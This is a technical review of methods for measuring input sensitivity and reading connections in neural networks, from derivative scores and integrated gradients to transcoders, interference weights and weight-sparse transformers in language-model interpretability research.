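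Total indices don't resolve the ambiguity either. They are defined by redrawing one input while keeping the others fixed, which creates combinations that never occur in the data, and the bound of Sobol' and Kucherenko also assumes independent inputs. Weight decay would select ½x₁ + ½x₂ because it has the smallest sum of squared coefficients of all the functions that fit. But that result comes from the training method and isn't evidence that both inputs matter.

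### Units of measurement

Changing an input's units can reverse a ranking of inputs by their derivatives. Suppose a model of crop yield has a slope of 2 per degree of temperature and 0.01 per millimetre of rain. Temperature then appears 200 times as important as rain. If rain is measured in metres instead, its slope is 10, and it appears five times as important as temperature.

Song and Li prevent this by multiplying each score by the input's standard deviation. If temperature typically varies by 5 degrees and rainfall by 500 millimetres, the scores are 10 and 5 in either unit. Standardising the inputs before training has the same effect, and Pizarroso and colleagues warn that derivatives may mislead without this kind of normalisation. According to *Application of Stochastic and Deterministic Techniques for Uncertainty Quantification and Sensitivity Analysis* (2019), Morris's effects also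 need it to rank inputs with different units.

The bounds on the total index already include this correction. For an input uniformly distributed over [a, b], Lamboni and colleagues give the bound as (b − a)²νᵢ / (π² Var f). Changing the input's units multiplies the squared range and divides the squared derivative by the same factor, so the bound doesn't change.

Standardising makes the score depend on the dataset as well as the function. The same model gets a lower rainfall score in a region where rainfall hardly varies, which is reasonable if the question is what drives the variation there. A few extreme values can also inflate an input's standard deviation and therefore its score. Standardising doesn't help with the ripple, whose two inputs already have the same range, or with inputs that duplicate each other.

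### Repairs and their costs

Several methods correct some of these errors, but none of the four below corrects all of them:

| Method | Ripple | Steep step | Jump | Identical inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite differences over large steps | Corrected | Corrected | Corrected | Not corrected |
| Integrated gradients | Corrected with enough points on the path | Corrected with enough points on the path | Not corrected | Not corrected |
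| Alpha-curves | Not corrected | Visible if a data point hits the slope | Not corrected | Not corrected |
| Averaging over chosen operating points | Not corrected | Visible if a chosen point hits the slope | Not corrected | Not corrected |

Finite differences measure an input's effect directly by moving the input a realistic amount, but they require one extra run per input at each data point. With 1,000 inputs, that makes 1,001 runs. Kucherenko and Iooss note that reverse-mode differentiation, the technique that neural-network software uses, gives all the derivatives at once for at most four to six times the computation of a single run. Finite differences also require the user to choose the step, and a bad choice can hide an effect, as the example with cos(6πx₂) showed.

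**Integrated gradients.** This method starts from a reference point b, moves in a straight line to the data point x, and averages the derivative along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( b + t(x − b) ) dt

For a smooth function, the scores of all inputs add up to f(x) − f(b). In the ripple example, with b = (0, 0), the positive and negative derivatives cancel along the path, and the score of x₂ never exceeds 0.01 in absolute value. The method also detects the yes/no switch if the path runs from one of its values to the other.

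Software replaces the integral with a sum of derivatives computed at points on the path. Following the ripple's 159 cycles takes several hundred points, and a path of 50 points will usually miss a step of width 0.001. The scores also depend on b. If b and x lie on the same side of a step, the input scores zero. For the identical inputs, a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives scores of (1, 0) for f and (100, −99) for g, the same as their Jacobians.

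**Alpha-curves.** Averages hide how the slopes are distributed. In *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks* (2023), Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues propose plotting a whole family of averages for each input:

M(α) = ( (1/n) Σₜ |∂f/∂xᵢ (x⁽ᵗ⁾)|^α )^(1/α)

At α = 1 this is the mean absolute derivative, and at α = 2 it is the root mean square. As α increases, steep points count for more, and in the limit only the steepest one matters. A curve that starts low and then climbs shows that the input has steep slopes at a few data points, which is a reason not to delete the input just because its average derivative is low. The computation needs only the derivatives already calculated.

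A steep slope at a few points doesn't make an input important, however. The paper's main test function is

y = x₁² + 2x₂ + 0.1 ∛x₃

with normally distributed inputs. The curve for x₃ starts near 0.08, far below the 2 for x₂, but rises above it at high α. Pizarroso and colleagues present this as local importance that other methods miss. But moving x₃ from −1 to 1 changes the output by only 0.2, compared with 4 for x₂, and x₃ supplies about 0.13% of the variance.

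The right-hand end of that curve also depends on the sample size. The slope of a cube root is infinite at zero, so the steepest sampled slope depends on how close the nearest data point is to zero. A sample 1,000 times as large would typically make it 100 times as steep. The paper's theorem assumes a function with continuous second derivatives, which the cube root doesn't have. A rising curve also doesn't show whether the cause is an interaction with other inputs or a nonlinear effect of the input itself, as Pizarroso and colleagues acknowledge.

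**Averaging over chosen operating points.** One can average derivatives over a grid of chosen states instead of the data. Some of these states may lie where the units aren't saturated, but the result depends on the grid. For the yes/no switch with a weight of 20, a grid of 11 evenly spaced points from −1 to 1 gives an average slope of 1.8, because one point falls exactly at zero. A grid of 10 points gives 0.2. The correct average over the interval is 1.

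### Recovering the circuit of a simulated zebrafish

In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Google researchers Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) applied this last method to networks with a known answer. They used a simulation of a larval zebrafish that swims in response to moving patterns. The part of its nervous system that they modelled has 36 units, and its true Jacobian is available because the simulation is a computer program.

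A language model wrote and revised programs that predict the units' activity from their previous activity and the sensory input. Each search tried up to 500 programs and kept those with the lowest prediction error. One search received only the data. Another also received a wiring diagram that listed which connections exist, but not their strengths or signs. The training data covered three patterns of motion, and a fourth was reserved for testing.

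Lueckmann and colleagues read the connections by differentiating each unit's next value with respect to every unit's current value, with the sensory input set to zero. Saturated units have almost no slope, so the researchers averaged the Jacobian over 11 states. In each state, all 36 units had the same activity, which ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The Jacobian error is the square root of the sum of squared differences between a program's averaged Jacobian and the true circuit's. The table compares the best-scoring program from each search.

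| Error | Without wiring diagram | With wiring diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions, familiar patterns | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Predictions, new pattern | 0.13995 | 0.00027 |
| Averaged Jacobian | 8.33 | 0.26 |
| Response to a sudden disturbance, at rest | 0.27 | 0.04 |

Both programs predicted familiar patterns almost perfectly on a scale from 0 to 1, but their Jacobian errors differed by a factor of 32. This is strong evidence against the claim in *NeuralSens*. A similar gap appeared across the 50 best programs from each search, with median Jacobian errors of 7.58 and 0.34. The failure on the new pattern was less typical, since the median error there without the diagram was 0.0083, compared with 0.14 for the best-scoring program.

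In the true circuit, a group of 24 units responds to eight units that process visual motion. The program without the diagram instead predicted the 24 units mostly from their own previous activity. The simulation records activity every millisecond, so their previous activity is probably a close stand-in for the visual signal, much as x₂ was for x₁.

The Jacobian comparison averages signed slopes, so positive and negative slopes at different states can cancel. The 11 states are artificial and probably never occur in the fish, and training barely constrains a program's slopes there. The search also took the list of absent connections from the wiring diagram, which accounts for part of the lower Jacobian error.

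The disturbance test doesn't depend on derivatives. Lueckmann and colleagues switched on one unit at a time, or all of them together, and followed the activity for 256 steps. The program with the wiring diagram was again much closer to the true circuit, so the difference between the two programs isn't just due to how the study averaged its Jacobians.

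## Language models: weights between learned features and what happens on real text

Each of the 36 units in the simulated zebrafish circuit had a known role, so each entry in its Jacobian had a clear meaning. The hidden units of a language model usually have no such role. A single unit is often active on several unrelated kinds of text, and most concepts involve many units. Researchers therefore describe the model's activity in terms of learned features before reading its connections. The inputs are then earlier features, and the output is a later feature or the prediction of the next word.

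### Features and virtual weights

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It represents each token by a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a feedforward network that processes each token separately.

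A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to rebuild a model's internal numbers as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each vector belongs to a feature, and many features match a recognisable concept, such as Polish surnames. A transcoder works similarly, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the MLP. Every feature has an encoder vector, which determines how active it is for a given input, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. The dot product of an earlier feature's decoder vector dᵢ and a later feature's encoder vector eⱼ is the virtual weight between them:

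Vᵢⱼ = dᵢ · eⱼ

This is a signed path sum with one route through each number in the residual stream. Unlike in earlier examples, the sum omits no slopes, because the residual stream only adds. If we ignore the rescaling steps in many models, Vᵢⱼ is the exact derivative of feature j's total input with respect to feature i's activation along these routes, so it already includes any cancellation within the stream.

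Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used this to split each connection into two factors:

contribution of i to j = (activation of i on this token) × Vᵢⱼ

Only the first factor depends on the text. With SAEs before and after an MLP, this split isn't possible, because the derivative of the later feature with respect to the earlier one includes the slopes of the MLP's hidden units, which change from token to token. A transcoder avoids this by moving the nonlinearity into the features' own activations, but it only approximates the MLP.

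The fixed factor can show what a feature does without any example text. For one feature in GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the encoder vector by each vocabulary token's vector. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to surnames, mainly Polish ones.

### Interference between features

A model can have far more features than its residual stream has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features' vectors then can't all be at right angles to each other, so many unrelated features have nonzero virtual weights between them. Researchers call these unwanted connections interference weights.

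Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, study a small network that squeezes 100 features through 20 dimensions and then tries to restore them:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Ideally, the table of virtual weights WᵀW would have 1 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else, but 20 dimensions are too few for that. If every diagonal entry is 1, the squared entries must sum to at least 100²/20 = 500. The diagonal accounts for 100 of this, which leaves at least 400 for the other 9,900 entries, so their typical size is at least 0.2. These nonzero connections do limited harm because each feature is active only 2% of the time, so two unrelated features are rarely active together.

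Olah and colleagues define an interference weight in two ways. The first is the difference between the observed weight and the weight in an ideal network with room for every feature. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it lowers the network's loss or leaves it unchanged. When they trained the toy network twice from different random starting points, the real weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in the two networks were unrelated.

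In a second toy network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated task, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so no threshold can separate them. Olah and colleagues call their note very preliminary and ask readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

### Weighting connections by co-activation

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, reports the same problem in full-scale language models. The researchers trained cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to the outputs of all later MLPs, on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. In the 18-layer model, one feature promoted names of games, but many of the features connected to it by the largest virtual weights had no clear relation to games.

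Their remedy is to multiply each virtual weight by a statistic that shows how often the two features are active together on real text. With aᵢ and aⱼ for the activations, and E for the average over tokens, the simpler version is the expected residual attribution:

ERAᵢⱼ = E[ aᵢ · 1(aⱼ > 0) ] · Vᵢⱼ

The term 1(aⱼ > 0) equals 1 when feature j is active and 0 otherwise. The second version, TWERA, gives more weight to tokens on which the target feature is strongly active:

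TWERAᵢⱼ = ( E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ] ) · Vᵢⱼ

Ranking the game feature's connections by TWERA removed many unrelated features from the top of the list. Another game-name feature and a feature for Ultimate frisbee, which already had large virtual weights, stayed there.

An invented example with four source features shows how the ranking changes. The middle column gives the fraction in the TWERA formula, which is the source's average activation weighted by the target's activation.

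| Source feature | Virtual weight | Weighted average activation | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never active together with the target | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Often active together with the target | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Strongly active on almost all text | 0.05 | 20 | 1.0 |
| Switches the target off | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |

TWERA correctly drops the first source, but it ranks the third source highest because that feature is always active, even though its virtual weight is tiny. It also gives the fourth source a score of zero, despite its strong effect, because the target is never active when that source is. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that many extremely small virtual weights had high TWERA scores in their data, and that the method doesn't handle inhibition well.

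Restricting the analysis to a narrow kind of text also reduces interference. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining virtual weights made sense without any reweighting. For example, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 directly promoted answers ending in 5.

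They tested their connections by intervention, using graphs for single prompts in which each edge is a feature's activation times its weight to another feature. To compute the influence of one feature on another, they took the edges' absolute values, scaled the edges into each feature to add up to 1, multiplied the edges along each path, and summed the products over all paths. The resulting matrix of influences resembles a connectivity matrix, except that it includes activations. They then switched off the earlier feature in the original model and measured the change in the later one. The rank correlation between influence and measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean an identical order.

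Even a good score may reflect the transcoder more than the model it replaces. The largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the model on only half of the test prompts. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy model whose true circuit is known, and shows that these transcoders can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps, which gives the same output through the wrong connections. Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible case in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other over several layers, but the cross-layer transcoder shows them all arising in the first.

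### Removing virtual weights one at a time

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a 4,096-token vocabulary, then replaced its MLP with a transcoder. The resulting model has about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs.

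They scored these weights in two ways. A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when they remove it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much removing it changes the predicted probabilities, for better or worse. For a weight w from a source with activation s to the output for token j, which has predicted probability pⱼ, the effectiveness is

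½ w² · E[ s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) ]

A large weight therefore scores low if its source is rarely active, or if token j is always very unlikely when the source is active.

The token "IN", for example, occurs in capitalised words such as ACETYLCHOLINE. Its largest direct virtual weight promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight's effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the token's most effective weights, and removing it slightly improves predictions. Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E", the correct ending of ACETYLCHOLINE, second.

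Raw weights are sometimes helpful. The largest weights for a feature active on Chinese text linked it to Chinese punctuation and to the byte codes from which the model assembles Chinese characters. However, the largest weights for a feature active on French word endings linked it to Arabic script.

A third feature, active on line breaks in computer code, had its largest positive weights from token positions. But position also affects this feature through attention, and the direct and attention contributions almost cancelled, leaving a roughly constant total. A virtual weight accounts for cancellation within its own route, but not between the direct route and the route through attention.

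Turner and colleagues also removed many weights at once, starting with the least effective. The unpruned model's loss is 3.38 nats per token.

| Share of virtual weights removed | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

Removing the smallest weights first did far more damage than removing the same number of weights with the lowest effectiveness. Ranking by effectiveness had no such advantage only for the negative weights from features to outputs.

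The reason may be another form of saturation, which the formula misses. Suppose a feature lowers a token's score by 10 units, leaving the token with a probability of 0.00001. The formula gives ½ · 100 · 0.00001, or 0.0005. But removing the weight would raise the token's probability to about 18%, and the change in the predictions that the formula approximates would be about 0.2. Effectiveness is a local estimate, so it underrates a weight that has already pushed a probability close to zero. For weights that lead to features instead of outputs, Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by recomputing the feature's activation without the weight.

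The experiment didn't produce a short list of real connections. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, although many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Even a tenth of the 331 million weights would be more than ten times the number of parameters in the original model. However, Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness. Finding those weights by removing them one at a time already takes a lot of computation in this tiny model. Turner and colleagues suspect that a different set of features would help more than a better score.

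### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

If the choice of features determines how readable the connections are, one can train the features with that in mind. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train two SAEs together, one on the inputs of an MLP and one on its outputs. For each token, both SAEs keep only the k most active features. The training objective is

(reconstruction errors of both SAEs) + (λ/k²) · Σ |Jⱼᵢ|

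where Jⱼᵢ is the derivative of output feature j with respect to input feature i. The language model itself doesn't change. This differs from the Jacobian penalties in forecasters, which alter the function that the network learns. Here the penalty selects a description of a fixed function in which each output feature depends strongly on only a few input features.

With about 32,000 features on each side and 1,000 tokens in a batch, the full Jacobians would have about a trillion entries. Farnik and colleagues reduce the work in two steps:

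1. They compute derivatives only between active features. With k = 32, that leaves 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries per token, about a million times fewer.
2. They write the result out with the chain rule instead of having software differentiate each output separately.

Let U hold the decoder vectors of the active input features and R the encoder vectors of the active output features. Then

J = R W⁽²⁾ D(x) W⁽¹⁾ U

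The middle part, W⁽²⁾ D(x) W⁽¹⁾, is the MLP's Jacobian. Training such a pair on Pythia-70m, a small open language model, took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE.

The penalty greatly reduced the number of large derivatives. In one layer of the larger Pythia-410m, the median pair of features had a mean absolute derivative of 0.0007, while for one of the strongest pairs the derivative reached 0.40. Both features in that strong pair are active just before the "'t" in words such as "didn't".

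A penalty on absolute values could shrink every derivative without making the connections sparser. Farnik and colleagues checked for this with norms that depend mostly on the few largest entries, and these norms hardly changed. They also reset every decoder vector to length 1 after each training step. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by lengthening the output features' decoder vectors and scaling down their activations to match.

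With a moderate penalty, the SAEs preserved the language model's performance almost as well as ordinary SAEs, and their features scored about as well on automatic tests of interpretability. The Jacobians were much sparser for trained language models than for the same models with random weights, so the method alone doesn't explain the sparsity.

### Whether the derivative predicts a larger change

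Farnik and colleagues tested how well the derivatives predict larger changes. They lowered an input feature's activation by 1, a substantial change since the median activation was 2.5, and compared the resulting change in the output feature with the change the derivative predicted. The two nearly matched for 97.7% of 10 million input-output feature pairs in Pythia-410m.

They also traced the whole curve from input to output for 10,000 pairs. The curve was a straight line for 88% of them. For another 10%, it was flat up to a threshold, where it jumped and then continued as a straight line. The remaining 2% had some other shape. When the curve is a straight line, the derivative gives the exact effect of a finite change.

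Most pairs have a derivative near zero and hardly change, so the 97.7% agreement mostly reflects easy cases. With 1,024 active pairs per token, the remaining 2.3% is about 24 pairs per token. In most of these failures, the derivative was close to zero but the output feature changed a lot, because the input had crossed the threshold where the curve jumps. The derivative could therefore miss much more than 2.3% of the large effects, but Farnik and colleagues don't report that share.

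The Jacobian also omits every output feature that is off for the current token, so an input feature that keeps another feature off gets a zero, as it does under TWERA. So far the method covers only one MLP at a time, without attention.

### What a dataset can hide

TWERA, effectiveness and averaged Jacobians all depend on a collection of text. They leave out any connection between two features that never occur together in that text, even if an unusual prompt could activate both. Virtual weights include such connections. Similarly, in the hand-worked network, x₁ could switch off the effect of x₂, but only outside the range of the data. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail.

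This advantage is hard to use when a tiny model has 331 million virtual weights and most of the large ones may never matter. To try to make the weights themselves readable, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Unlike a network thresholded after training, these networks can adapt to the loss of the small weights as training continues.

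They then looked for the smallest circuit in each model that could perform one of 20 simple tasks while every other unit was held at its average value. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. One circuit determines whether a string of text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. It uses nine of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network. Disabling only the units in a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task.

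Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two, and its weights reveal behaviour that the task's examples don't. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages the signal over all tokens so far, and predicts a double bracket if the average is high enough. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket over 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists wrongly, and it did. They also made it close a simple list with two brackets by placing unmatched opening brackets in a comment beforehand. The failure on long lists also occurred in ordinary models of similar ability.

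Gao and colleagues still needed task data to find this circuit. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and they doubt that anyone could trace it from the weights alone. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability.

For this reason they also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned maps that translate between the two models' activity. Changing the sparse model's quotation-mark signal and translating that change into the ordinary model's activity made the ordinary model much more likely to predict the other type of quotation mark. A second test, on colons at the end of a line of code, showed a weaker effect.

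### Testing sparse weights by ablation

A small circuit that performs a task isn't necessarily the one that the full model uses. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Drori replicated the main results of Gao and colleagues but presented evidence that the extracted circuits don't match the models' true computations. The search favors small circuits that perform the task well, so it may find a shortcut that the full model doesn't rely on. Gao and colleagues note that holding units at their average isn't a perfect test.

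Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid choosing a task. They test single weights on text that resembles a model's training data:

1. Set one weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change most.
2. Have a language model write short rules that describe those places, such as "the token follows a quotation mark".
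3. Keep the weight at zero everywhere except where a rule applies, and measure how much of the lost performance returns.
4. Do the reverse, restoring the weight only where the rule doesn't apply.

A rule passes if step 3 recovers at least 75% of the loss, step 4 recovers at most 25%, and the rule covers at most half of the text. The table shows the share of nonzero MLP weights with a passing rule. The last column requires a reliably high average score over ten new samples of text.

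| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on simple stories give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. Sparse training raised the share of reliably explained weights from 1.5% to 9.6%. The gap is partly because a dense model spreads its computation over many more weights, few of which have a measurable effect on their own. A short rule reliably explained about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models. The rest may take part in several unrelated computations, or their role may be too complicated for a short rule to describe.
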